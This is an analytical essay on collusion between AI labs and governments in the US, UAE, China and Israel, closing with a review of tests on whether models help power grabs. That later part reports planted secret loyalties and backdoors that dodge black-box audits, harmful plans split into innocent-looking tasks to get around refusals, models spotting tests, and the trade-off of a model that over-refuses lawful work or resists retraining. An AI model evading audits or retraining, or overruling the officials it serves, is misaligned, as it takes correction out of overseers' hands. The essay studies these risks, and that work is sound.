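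The case against Sacks is that he had many ways to profit and that the people who excused him worked for the same president he did. No public record ties a particular decision of his to a profit on a particular investment. In March 2026 he became co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which can only give advice. *White House Announces PCAST Members* (Taylor, 2026) reported that almost all of the council's first 13 members were current or former chief executives of large technology companies. Fox Business' *Trump names David Sacks co-chair of tech advisory council* quoted a presidential adviser saying that Sacks would also keep his AI role, but the Revolving Door Project writes that he resigned from it that month.

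### Defence officials' shares

Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic, used to own shares in xAI. According to the ethics filings described in IBTimes UK's *Who is Emil Michael?*, he sold them on 9 January 2026 for between $5 million and $25 million. His return was between 400% and 4,800%, which implies he had earlier reported the stake at roughly $500,000 to $1 million. The ranges are wide because officials report their holdings in brackets. The buyer's identity is not public.

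Michael sold seven weeks before the Pentagon's deadline for Anthropic, so these shares gave him no financial reason to carry out the threat. But he was already discussing Claude's restrictions with Anthropic in December, when he still owned part of its competitor xAI. The statute required him to stay out of those talks only if they would directly and predictably affect xAI's value. At that stage the two sides were arguing about contract terms, so he could say any effect on xAI was speculative. A cautious ethics lawyer would probably still have told him to let somebody else negotiate.

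Jacobin's *A Top Pentagon AI Gatekeeper Has a Stake in Anthropic’s Rival* reported in March 2026 that Michael had a multimillion-dollar stake in a direct competitor of Anthropic. If the competitor was xAI, he had sold the stake two months earlier.

Some reported conflicts of interest are small. *Army leader is personally investing money in this defense contractor* (Levinthal, 2026) reported that Michael Obadal, the Army's under secretary, bought between $1,001 and $15,000 of shares in SpaceX, xAI's owner, on the day SpaceX went public in June 2026. SpaceX had no Army contracts, and an Army spokesman said Obadal had bought the shares through an ordinary broker. Federal ethics rules allow officials to work on a contract with a listed company while holding up to $15,000 in it.

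### Executives in the Army Reserve

On 13 June 2025, the Army made four technology executives part-time lieutenant colonels in a new unit called Detachment 201. They were Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI, and Bob McGrew, a former OpenAI research chief who was advising another AI company, Thinking Machines Lab (U.S. Army Reserve, 2025). Their job was to advise senior officers, for instance on how to recruit and train people with technical skills.

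The Army's account of the safeguards changed over the following year. Two weeks after the ceremony, Military.com published *Tech Executives Commissioned as Senior Army Officers Won't Recuse Themselves* (2025). An Army spokesman told reporters that the four would not make purchasing decisions and that favouring one company would defeat the Army's purpose of competition. In June 2026, when the Army added three more executives, another spokesman told DefenseScoop (2026) that the officers had to stay out of any matter affecting their financial interests, file a confidential financial disclosure and take yearly ethics training.

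OpenAI's Pentagon agreement became public three days after Weil became an Army officer. The Pentagon must have negotiated most of it before then, so his work as an officer can't explain it. Access to senior officers might still help the executives' companies in less visible ways, such as by letting them learn early what the Army plans to buy. According to The Next Web, their companies held billions of dollars in defence contracts.

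The argument for such appointments is strong. Few career officials have built a frontier model or run a large software company, and the government can't match what labs pay. If officials had to sell everything they owned before giving any advice, many of the best-informed people would refuse. A government without its own experts is also more exposed to regulatory capture.

Strict recusal can deprive the government of much of the expertise it wanted. An Army official told DefenseScoop that Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, could not deal with any AI programme in his Army role, and that he had been useful on managing talent instead. The Army could reasonably accept that loss for a part-time adviser, but it would be much harder to accept for the president's main adviser on AI, who would have to stay out of most of the job. It would be safer to fill a post like that with someone who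 has left the industry and sold the relevant investments.

### From government to the labs

People who move from government to a lab bring knowledge of how officials decide and whom to call. The table gives some examples.

| Person | Government post | Company post | Time between | Soon afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Nakasone | Director of the NSA, to 2024 | OpenAI's board | 4 months | A Pentagon agreement a year later, as for three rivals |
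| Elizabeth Kelly | Head of the US AI Safety Institute, to 2025 | Anthropic | Months | No known favour |
| Dina Powell McCormick | Deputy national security adviser, to 2018 | President of Meta | 8 years | The government appealed its antitrust defeat by Meta the same month |
| Chris Liddell | White House deputy chief of staff, to 2021 | Anthropic's board | 5 years | The Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic the same month |
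| Dean Ball | White House AI adviser, to 2025 | OpenAI | Almost a year | A public attack by a Pentagon official |
| Dan Driscoll | Army secretary, to 2026 | OpenAI | 2 months | Too early to tell |

Driscoll's move raises the most obvious questions because it came so soon after he resigned. As Army secretary, he had pushed the military to buy commercial software rather than commission its own, according to *OpenAI’s hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation* (Rogelberg, 2026). That policy could help OpenAI and its competitors, but no public evidence suggests that he had the job in mind when he promoted it. He had also reportedly clashed with Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth before leaving, so OpenAI may have gained more from his knowledge than from ties to Pentagon leaders.

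Ball's job at OpenAI is to lead a team working on the company's policies for advanced AI and its internal governance, according to Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI*. Some officials leave government without joining a lab. Sriram Krishnan, who helped shape the AI Action Plan, left the White House in June 2026 to start an institution focused on AI policy, according to Constantin's *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down* (2026).

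### Why shared staff may still fall out

Musk had more personal access to Trump than any other AI lab owner, but their partnership broke down within days after Musk left DOGE. In early June 2025, Musk attacked Trump's tax and spending bill. Trump threatened to cancel the government's contracts with Musk's companies, and Musk threatened to retire the spacecraft that carries American astronauts to the International Space Station, then backed down. On 5 July, Musk announced that he would start a new political party.

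The Pentagon's agreement with xAI became public nine days later, so it was probably not a reward for loyalty. The Wall Street Journal reported that officials also reviewed SpaceX's contracts and concluded that most were too important to cancel. Being hard to replace probably protected Musk's companies more than his months in government did. Musk and Trump later reconciled, though Trump left both Musk and Sam Altman off the first list of members for the science council (Goldman, 2026, *Trump taps Zuckerberg, Huang, Ellison for tech advisory council*).

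Ball's former colleagues publicly criticized him in July 2026, soon after he joined OpenAI. He had predicted that the administration would eventually make it legally risky for companies to use Chinese AI models. Sacks asked whether Ball was calling for regulatory capture, since OpenAI would benefit from such a policy. Michael called him the AI industry's "supreme village idiot", according to Axios' *Top Pentagon official blasts OpenAI's Dean Ball*. Ball replied that he had not been recommending the policy. The quarrel could bring OpenAI more government scrutiny, according to Axios. Hiring a former official may therefore have worsened the company's relations with the administration.

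Officials who once invested in AI companies don't necessarily favor the industry. In October 2026, nine months after selling his xAI shares, the Pentagon's Emil Michael vowed to use export controls and other powers against AI companies that didn't cooperate with the government, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*.

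## Alliances between rulers and technology firms outside the United States

Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan of the United Arab Emirates combines public office and private control much more completely than David Sacks, who needed ethics waivers to shape US policy on AI while he held technology investments. Tahnoon is the national security adviser and a brother of the president, and he chairs and controls G42, the country's leading AI company, according to The Decoder. He also chairs MGX, an investment firm with minority stakes in OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic.

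### One man on both sides

If the UAE's security services wanted G42's help with surveillance, Tahnoon could make the request for the government and accept it for the company. He would not need to offer G42 anything in return. G42's managers could hardly refuse him, and few people in the country could inspect the arrangement. The national council can advise the government but not overrule it, and local newspapers rarely criticise the ruling families.

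G42 needs American chips, and officials in Washington could refuse them to Tahnoon. In 2024, under US pressure, G42 said it had sold its investments in China. Microsoft then invested $1.5 billion in the company and got a seat on its board. Because American officials had the power to refuse, any suspicious exchange is more likely to involve them than Emirati officials.

Four days before Donald Trump took office in January 2025, two of Tahnoon's lieutenants signed a contract to buy 49% of World Liberty Financial, a Trump family cryptocurrency company, for $500 million. Both men held top positions at G42, according to *How a ‘spy sheikh’ bought 49% of the Trump family’s flagship crypto* (Weiss, 2026). That spring, MGX invested $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance and paid in USD1, a World Liberty coin designed to stay worth one dollar. A company that issues such coins can invest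 the dollars it receives and keep the interest. At 4% interest, $2 billion would earn $80 million a year for as long as the coins stayed in use.

The Decoder reports that two weeks after the USD1 deal, the White House approved an arrangement to give the UAE hundreds of thousands of advanced AI chips, many of them for G42. The two countries' presidents then unveiled the first phase of an AI campus in Abu Dhabi that would eventually use five gigawatts, about the output of five large nuclear reactors. G42 would lead the consortium building it, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025).

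In July 2026, the Commerce Department went further and let G42 and its subsidiary Core42 buy AI chips without licences, according to Freifeld (2026) in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*. The same rule covered American companies operating in the UAE, such as Amazon and xAI. In one sentence of the 17-page document, the department also promised to "favorably review" applications involving MGX, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren called for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify about it.

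World Liberty told Weiss that any link between the investment and the chips was "100% false". The White House said there was no conflict of interest because Trump's children managed his assets in a trust, though he can still benefit if the assets gain value. Trump said he didn't know about the stake, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Denies Knowledge of $500 Million Abu Dhabi Crypto Stake* (2026).

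The payments came before the chips, and both were worth a great deal. This is consistent with a trade, but nobody has published a request linking the two. The Commerce Department justified the 2026 rule partly by the UAE's help against Iran, and The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war* also described the chips as a reward. Rewarding that help is a plausible motive for the rule, but it cannot explain the May 2025 arrangement, because the war began in February 2026.

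A better innocent explanation for the earlier arrangement is that the administration wanted Gulf states to use American rather than Chinese technology. In November 2025, US officials let Saudi Arabia's AI company, Humain, buy as many advanced chips as G42 could. This suggests a regional policy, although Saudi investors also had business with Trump's relatives.

People also disagree about whether the chips are safe in the UAE. Core42's chief executive argued that the new rule would strengthen AI security (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). Critics fear that G42 could rent its computing power to China (Mattone, 2026, *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese*). Mattone adds that G42 must "become American" within nine months, which would presumably give Washington more control over it.

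### How China directs private labs

China's leaders can influence an AI lab without owning it. The Company Law requires firms to let the Communist Party set up organisations inside them, and the party's constitution calls for one wherever at least three party members work. At the end of 2017, the party counted organisations in 73% of private firms. In a state-owned company, the party committee discusses major decisions before the board takes them. In a private firm, its formal role is smaller, mainly to see that the firm follows the law and party policy. Some committees probably do little beyond holding study sessions, but one that includes senior executives gives officials an easy way to tell the firm what they want.

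Special management shares, often called golden shares, give the Chinese state more power over a company than their size would suggest. In 2021, a state-backed firm bought 1% of the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, which owns TikTok and develops AI models. The stake gave the firm the right to appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors, which a 1% shareholder would not normally have. A state fund later took a similar stake in a subsidiary of Alibaba, another large AI developer.

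China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 applies to companies whether or not the state owns shares in them. Article 7 requires organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with intelligence work "in accordance with the law", and to keep what they learn about it secret. Other articles require the agencies to respect people's rights, so the law doesn't formally entitle them to everything they might want. But a company that thought a request went too far would have to challenge it in courts that the Communist Party also controls. Yahoo lost its challenge to an American surveillance order in 2008, but the president could not remove the judges who heard the case.

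DeepSeek, one of China's best-known labs, began in 2023 as a private company funded by a hedge fund that its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had co-founded. In February 2025, weeks after one of its models became famous abroad, Liang attended a meeting between Xi Jinping and leading businesspeople. In August, the Financial Times reported that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips. The training ran into technical problems, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips for training while still trying to run the model on Huawei's. If the report is right, officials could influence an important engineering decision but let the company reverse it when it didn't work.

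It is less clear how much DeepSeek helps the armed forces. In June 2025, a senior US official told Reuters that the company had willingly supported China's military and intelligence operations. But in 2026, the Cairo Review found no evidence that Chinese AI labs were deeply involved in the military-industrial complex. Chinese military buyers have mentioned DeepSeek in procurement documents, but this is weak evidence of cooperation because anyone, including an army, can download and use its models without asking the company.

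The Cairo Review calls China's approach "state steering". Officials register models, allocate computing power, set standards and buy services, and they can press state-owned companies to partner with private labs. The Review argues that a sudden takeover could drive away the researchers and slow the work that made a lab valuable. This gives the labs some bargaining power, even if they can't openly refuse an order.

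That bargaining power has limits. In the United States, being hard to replace probably protected Elon Musk's companies during his quarrel with Trump. According to The Cairo Review, a Chinese lab that became indispensable and resisted guidance would give Beijing a reason to consider harsher measures. Officials would probably start with tighter licensing, compulsory access or direct instructions, and seize the company only if these failed. Officials can act quickly, as businesspeople saw in 2020, when regulators stopped the record share sale of Ant Group, a payments company, days after its founder, Jack Ma, criticised them in public.

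Chinese AI firms can benefit from this relationship, as facial-recognition companies did by selling to the police, but there is little sign that it gives their executives power over the party. A meeting with Xi may help a founder get chips or permits, but Xi can withdraw his favour at any time. "Command" is therefore usually a more accurate word than "collusion" for what national leaders ask of a lab. Collusion is still possible at lower levels of government, where a provincial official and a local firm could, for example, misuse police data and hide the misuse from party inspectors in Beijing.

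### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Israel's military had no authority over Microsoft, an American company, so it had to persuade the company to work with it. In late 2021, Yossi Sariel, then head of the military intelligence unit Unit 8200, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, near Seattle. Engineers from both organisations then built a separate area for the unit inside Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, a joint investigation with The Guardian and the Hebrew news site Local Call, reported in August 2025 that the unit had used this area to store recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls.

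The reporters drew on leaked Microsoft documents and interviews with 11 people from the company and Israeli intelligence. Unit 8200's own servers could previously hold the calls of tens of thousands of suspects. By July 2025, Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio, though the reporters could not tell how much of it belonged to Unit 8200. Three Israeli intelligence sources said officers had used the recordings to plan airstrikes in Gaza. Several sources said the system had saved Israeli lives by revealing planned attacks, but one said officers also searched it for an excuse when they wanted to arrest someone.

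In internal documents from 2023, Microsoft projected revenue of hundreds of millions of dollars over five years. The company told +972 Magazine that it had not known about any surveillance of civilians, that its work with the unit was about cybersecurity, and that Nadella had attended only ten minutes of the meeting. After publication, the Israeli military denied that Microsoft was storing or processing its data.

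Seven weeks after that denial, in September 2025, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that a review had found evidence supporting parts of the report, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands. Smith wrote in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had therefore disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of the defence ministry. Microsoft's standard terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians.

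Microsoft based this conclusion on its own accounts, emails and other business records, because it doesn't read customers' files, such as the recordings, in these investigations. Smith thanked The Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not access. A cloud company can therefore depend on journalists to discover misuse that it has the right to stop.

Microsoft found that employees in Israel had not been open with headquarters about how the military used the company's technology, according to Arab News' *Microsoft Israel chief to step down over spy probe*. Some of the engineers on the project had served in Unit 8200. Alon Haimovich, the head of Microsoft Israel, announced his departure in May 2026, and several other executives also left. Ynet's *What is happening at Microsoft Israel?* attributed the changes to the findings of an internal review, on which Microsoft would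 not comment.

If local managers deliberately hid the surveillance to keep a valuable customer, they colluded with officials against their own employer. If Nadella understood the project, headquarters was a partner in the collusion. The published evidence doesn't settle which happened. A senior source in Unit 8200 told +972 Magazine that Sariel bragged about his connection with Nadella and saw it as a way to expand surveillance of Palestinians, but that doesn't show what Nadella knew. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* says that its outside lawyers' findings did not change after September. It promises closer checks before national security contracts and a way for employees to report concerns anonymously, but it doesn't mention the departures.

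Microsoft's refusal was also partial. It still sells software, cloud services and AI translation to the ministry. Intelligence sources told The Guardian that the unit planned to move its recordings to Amazon.

### The secret terms of Project Nimbus

Amazon and Google might have had more difficulty cutting off the Israeli military because of the terms they had reportedly accepted. In 2021, the two companies won Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to provide cloud computing and AI to the Israeli government. The customers include the defence ministry and the military, according to The Intercept's *Israeli Weapons Firms Required to Buy Cloud Services From Google and Amazon* (2024).

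In October 2025, the same three news organisations described leaked finance ministry documents, including a final version of the contract. According to their account, republished by Pearls and Irritations as *‘No restrictions’ and a secret ‘wink’*, Israel imposed two unusual terms. The first stops the companies from suspending Israel's service, even if Israel violates their usual terms of use. The second requires them to warn Israel secretly if a foreign court orders them to hand over Israel's data and tell no one.

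The companies would send the warning as a payment in shekels within 24 hours. The amount would match the telephone code of the country that got the data, with zeros added to make four digits. The American code is 1, so a company would pay 1,000 shekels after an American order and 3,900 after an Italian one. If a company thought that even this would break the court's order, it would pay 100,000 shekels, so Israel would know that some country had its data but not which one.

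Israeli officials wrote in the documents that the arrangement "might collide" with US law. Former US prosecutors and other lawyers told The Guardian that it could violate gag orders, or at least defeat their purpose. Google said it was "categorically wrong" to suggest that it would evade its legal obligations. Amazon said it had no process for getting around confidentiality duties. Israel's finance ministry called the idea that the arrangement makes companies break the law "baseless". Neither company would say whether it had ever used the code, and nobody has published evidence of such a payment.

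Any government that keeps its records on a foreign company's servers risks losing them in a dispute or having another country read them, so Israel had a reason for the terms apart from hiding abuses. But Israeli officials also worried about lawsuits over human rights in the occupied territories and wanted to stop the companies from giving in to employees or activists. Accepting the terms reportedly helped Amazon and Google win the contract over Microsoft.

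Asser Institute's *Google skips due diligence for cloud services to Israel* (2025) reports that Google understood before signing the Nimbus contract that it might be unable to fully monitor how Israel used its software. The Guardian later reported that the Israeli military had uploaded 3.5 million photographs of Palestinians to use Amazon's facial-recognition service. After that report, in November 2026, an Amazon spokesperson said the company had no "visibility" into what customers run on its cloud, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon servers, report claims*. EFF, which had asked both companies about Nimbus since 2024, complained that Amazon ignored its letters and that Google promised answers but took no meaningful action.

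If the leaked terms are accurate, Nimbus comes closer to collusion than anything else described here. The companies got a large contract in return for a promise, kept secret from foreign courts, that would weaken those courts' power to investigate Israel. There are no reports that the companies also gained any say in how Israel is governed.

### What a comparison can show

| Arrangement | Who can refuse whom | Who can inspect it | What the company gained | Best description |
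|---|---|---|---|---|
| G42, MGX and the UAE | G42 cannot refuse Tahnoon, but Washington can refuse him chips | The ruling family, and US officials to some extent | Chips and investments, under a chairman who already had political power | One ruler in both roles, with an unproven trade abroad |
| Chinese labs and the party | Officials can refuse a lab almost anything, while labs can delay or bargain | Party and state bodies | Business and some access to leaders | Mostly command |
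| Microsoft and Unit 8200 | Either could walk away | Israeli officials, while Microsoft saw only its own records | Revenue | A contract that broke the supplier's terms, with possible collusion by local staff |
| Project Nimbus | The companies could refuse before signing, but reportedly not afterwards | Israeli officials, with little visibility for the companies | Revenue | Close to collusion, if the leaked terms are accurate |

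Collusion requires two parties who could each refuse. The more a ruler dominates a firm, the less the ruler needs to offer it and the less their arrangement resembles collusion. This doesn't make the public safer, because a ruler who can give orders avoids the bargaining and distrust that might otherwise stop two partners from seizing power together.

Microsoft's decision suggests that firms in democracies have more freedom to refuse, but the government it refused was foreign and had few ways to punish it. An Israeli company would have found it harder to refuse, and Anthropic suffered serious consequences for refusing its own government. The case is also limited evidence of whether a democracy's firms would help its leaders spy on voters, because most of the people under surveillance were Palestinians who cannot vote in Israeli elections.

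The evidence is much better for Israel than for the other two countries. Israeli officers and Microsoft employees talked to reporters, investors demanded answers, and the company published some of its findings, even though Israel has a military censor. Much of what is known about Tahnoon's dealings came from American newspapers and official documents. In China, company registers show golden shares and procurement notices show some military purchases, but an employee who leaked an intelligence agency's request could go to prison. If a Chinese lab had signed a contract like Nimbus, newspapers would probably never have learned of it. Counting scandals would therefore make Israel look the most collusive of the three.

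## Tests of whether AI models would take part in a power grab

Reporters learned what Unit 8200 kept on Microsoft's servers because people inside both organisations talked to them. If AI models had done those people's jobs, nobody inside could have told reporters, and the main internal check would have been whether the models agreed to do the work. A model's refusal is also weaker than a person's in some ways. A soldier who refuses an order can warn other soldiers, and a government needs time to replace a thousand soldiers who refuse. A model usually doesn't remember in one conversation what it refused in another, and its developer can retrain every copy at once.

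### What the companies have written down

In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) set out the values that Anthropic tries to train into Claude. Like Forethought, they worry that AI could replace the people whose cooperation a power grab has always needed. They therefore say Claude should refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, "even if the request comes from Anthropic itself" (quoted in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, California Law Review). To judge legitimacy, Claude should consider whether someone is gaining power by a fair process, whether courts, elections or the press could still hold that person to account, and whether the person is acting openly. A secret bargain between a chief executive and a president would probably fail all three tests.

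OpenAI relies more on promises about how it will let people use its models. The 27 October 2025 version of its *Model Spec* contains "red-line principles" against using the models for severe harms, including mass surveillance. According to *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026), a 2026 version opposes eroding civic participation. OpenAI explains in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it doesn't train models to choose which instructions to obey based on their own view of what is good for society, because that would mean "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". This worry is reasonable, but if OpenAI's own leaders wanted to cross a red line, this approach would leave the public heavily dependent on the company keeping its word.

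It is harder to tell which rules apply to models for government customers. OpenAI's red lines cover "all deployments", which should include secret ones, and its principles for national security partnerships also rule out mass domestic surveillance. Some of its other commitments cover only its own products. For example, it promises never to use hidden instructions to deliberately make ChatGPT less objective, but this wouldn't necessarily bind an agency that wrote its own instructions. Anthropic wrote its constitution for its general-access models and acknowledges that some specialised models don't fully fit it. The public knows about the two contract limits that the Pentagon disputed, but not how closely Claude Gov otherwise follows the constitution.

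A company can also change its rules. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic does not specify who has to approve an amendment. He thinks it is too early to make the document hard to change, because Anthropic will surely find mistakes in it. But unless someone other than the chief executive has to approve changes, the rule about requests from Anthropic itself may last only until the next round of training.

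### Requests from would-be dictators

There are few controlled tests of whether models follow such rules, and nearly all date from 2026. In March, *The Dictatorship Eval*, by the political scientist Hall, tested five models on 138 scenarios based on the methods of past authoritarian governments. The scenarios included building a surveillance system to repress people, spreading disinformation, and using customer data to find a company's critics. Other AI models graded the answers, and a model passed if it refused or meaningfully resisted the harmful part.

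Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every direct request. Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most of them, Grok 4 complied with half, and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80%. The models generally resisted less when Hall used euphemisms. They almost never resisted when he asked for a small change to code, even though the rest of the code made its purpose obvious. GPT-5.4 fixed a bug in a database for scoring citizens' behaviour without questioning what it was for. Claude added record-keeping to a system that gave worse answers to people it had identified as critics of the company. In a rare exception, Claude refused to improve a program for finding and disrupting dissidents.

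The coding results are the most worrying because much government and company work now consists of coding tasks. A ministry that wanted to track its opponents could ask a model for faster database searches and would have little need to explain why.

Newer models seem to do better. *The Alignment Tax*, a blog post by Live in the Future, gives results from the test's public leaderboard on 20 July 2026, when it covered 20 models and 103 scenarios that the test's makers had held back.

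| Model | Developer | Scenarios resisted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 91.3% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | Meta | 91.3% |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 90.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 85.4% |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | 66.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 53.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 11.7% |

Fable 5 resisted in 22 of 24 scenarios in which a series of coding requests gradually became more harmful. Claude Opus 4.8 resisted in only 12 of 24 scenarios in which the harm was hidden in a data file. These figures need some caution because the blog that reports them contradicts itself in places. For example, it says Meta's older Llama 4 Maverick refused every direct request, but gives it an overall score of 0%.

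Some of Claude's improvement may also come from training on Hall's test. His newsletter, Free Systems, reported that Anthropic had begun using the test to train and evaluate its models under the name "Undermining liberal democracy", and Anthropic publishes results under that name. Training on the test is a good way to fix the problem Hall found, but it makes later scores on similar scenarios less informative. Hall wants new scenarios that the labs haven't seen.

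### Requests from ambitious people

Martorell and colleagues tested 24 models, half American and half Chinese, on requests more ordinary than help with building a police state, such as displacing a superior or winning a licence that a competitor holds. None of the requests involved explicitly illegal methods. The models refused 3.1% of requests when the user would gain power at nobody's expense, 14.5% when someone else would lose power and the user would gain none, and 23.6% when the user would take power from someone else.

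Models refused 13.8% of requests to help take power from an individual, but 41.3% when the victim was a whole society. This is reassuring, since a coup takes power from a whole society, but models still gave some help with most requests that targeted one. Average refusal rates across all the power requests ranged from 1% to 35%, depending on the model. The researchers found no clear difference between models from American and Chinese developers.

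A persistent user would probably get further than these figures suggest, because each model had only one chance to answer. If a user could reword a refused request once, and the two answers were independent, a refusal rate of 24% would stop the user only about 6% of the time. That figure would be higher in practice, because a model that refuses once is more likely to refuse again. The researchers also switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, which made models refuse less often on average in a preliminary check on eight of them.

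Counting refusals can miss help that a model provides. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) warns that an answer can contain the language of a refusal and still include practical help with surveillance. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and Neudert, 2026) tested 17 models using examples from more than 2,100 real influence operations that authoritarian states had aimed at other countries. Most of the models helped at least some of the time, and some invented details that made the original claim more harmful.

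Claiming to be an official might also help someone get a model to take part in a power grab. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 had. Real officials would find it even easier, because they could prove who they were. None of these tests put a model inside a real ministry, with a genuine order from a superior and a plausible emergency.

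### Refusals that protect rulers

A model that refuses often may be a poor check on power, because it may refuse the people who are resisting a ruler. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave ten models the same political requests, changing only the country. Chinese-developed models were much more likely to refuse if the request concerned China. They refused especially often when asked to help people organise, even for a peaceful rally in support of the government. The models that refused most often were not the most resistant to rephrased requests.

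Western models may have a similar problem for other reasons. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026), by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, tested requests for flyers and poems criticising governments. Models refused 34% of these when the government was repressive and 14% when it was not. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison and Manuali, 2026) found that models refused 75.4% of requests to get around rules that were unjust, absurd or imposed by an illegitimate authority, or that had a justified exception. In most answers the models discussed why the rule might not deserve obedience, but they often still didn't help. After a successful coup, models like these might obey the new rulers' decrees and refuse to help the opposition.

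### Looking for a hidden loyalty

All these tests assume that a model behaves the same way for everyone. A model that is secretly loyal to one person could pass them all and still help that person. In Forethought's scenarios, a secret loyalty lets an executive take over through systems that other people trust.

Researchers have studied the problem by planting harmless or limited versions of such aims in models and asking others to find them. In *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to usually write secure code but insert flaws when they saw a particular cue. Standard safety training at the time did not reliably remove this hidden behaviour. The study did not show whether a determined auditor could find it.

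*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) describes a contest in which four teams examined a model to find its planted aim, which was unrelated to politics. Three teams could study the model's internal workings and training data, and all three found the aim. The fourth could only talk to the model, as an ordinary customer can, and did not find it.

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) tested how well auditors can detect a model's loyalty to a particular person or group through conversation alone. At first, an automated auditor knew only that the model might have a hidden objective. With the most generous hints, it knew whom the model served and that the loyalty would make the model give unsafe help under certain conditions. Even then, human reviewers confirmed loyal behaviour in only 40% to 70% of the 20 audits of each model.

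False alarms were just as serious a problem. At the smallest model size tested, reviewers saw loyal-looking answers in 40% of audits of the altered model and 70% of audits of the unaltered one. An alarm from that audit would therefore be weak evidence that the model had not been altered, which makes the audit useless for detecting the alteration. The models were also far smaller than frontier ones, and an auditor of a real product wouldn't know whose name to look for.

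Access to a model's internal workings seems to help a lot, but it is unclear how well the three teams' success would carry over to real models, because researchers have to practise on models whose aims they planted themselves. MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026) describes a study in which researchers used seven methods to train the same odd habits, such as a preference for Italian food, into models. They concluded that current practice models may be poor stand-ins for real ones. A ministry that buys a model usually gets neither its training data nor tools for examining its internal workings, so it would be in much the same position as the team that failed.

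### Retrained models and divided plans

Company insiders may be able to avoid the public model's refusals by using a version without safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 mentions such a "helpful-only" version, which the company uses for testing. Anthropic had both versions try to run an online influence campaign by themselves. The finished model refused, and the helpful-only version wasn't skilled enough. Less than six weeks later, Anthropic reported that the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 had scored within the range that the company associates with its threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive, partly because the targets were simulated people. As models become more skilled, it will matter more who has access to helpful-only versions.

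Hall accepts that a lab's chief executive or a powerful official could always get around a model's guardrails. An official could also divide a plan into tasks that look innocent. The model could clean up a list of addresses in one conversation, match it to voting records in another, and schedule police visits in a third. Human clerks might tell each other about their tasks, but the model would handle each task without information about the others unless somebody provided it.

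Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 could often tell tests from real use even when it didn't say so, according to a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*. Mowshowitz doubted that this had affected the results much so far. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* adds that the models that run and grade Anthropic's tests come largely from the same family as the model being tested, so they may share its blind spots. In a classified deployment, outsiders couldn't even check whether the model was the one the company had tested.

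### The danger of a model that overrules officials

A model that refuses improper orders will also refuse some proper ones. Hall gives the example of an official who asks for help to "streamline content moderation workflows", which could mean either routine administration or censorship. The model often doesn't have enough context to tell which. Suppose one government request in 1,000 is part of an attempt to seize power, and a model refuses 90% of those and 1% of lawful requests. Out of a million requests, it would refuse 900 that were part of such an attempt and 9,990 lawful ones, so about 92% of its refusals would be mistakes.

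The Alignment Tax goes further, arguing that the models that best resist dictators refuse requests broadly and so are less useful. The leaderboard can't show this because it doesn't measure how often models refuse legitimate work. Anthropic reported that Opus 5 rarely refused harmless requests, but the blog describes a real case in which safeguards on commercial models blocked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, from analysing an attack on its own systems.

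The Pentagon's complaint about unelected technology executives also applies to a model's refusals, because the company that trained the model shaped what the model would refuse. Anthropic itself treats a model that goes beyond refusing as a danger, and in its system card for Claude Opus 4.8 it lists "undermining decisions within major governments" among the ways a model could cause serious harm.

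To limit this danger, the constitution distinguishes refusal from resistance. Claude may openly decline to help, but it should not lie to the people legitimately responsible for it, sabotage their work or try to prevent them from retraining it. A lawful official whose request is refused can then use another model or ask a person. However, whoever controls the training can also train the model to stop refusing. If a model resisted retraining, it would be harder for a corrupt chief executive to misuse, but it would also be harder for anyone to correct if its values turned out to be wrong.

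## Checks that have been tried or proposed

A lab can train away its model's refusals, so a lasting check on collusion has to involve somebody outside the lab, usually a government official. An official may stop a chief executive who is acting alone, but is no help if the two are working together. Guarding against both requires an overseer who can discover their bargain and whom neither can dismiss.

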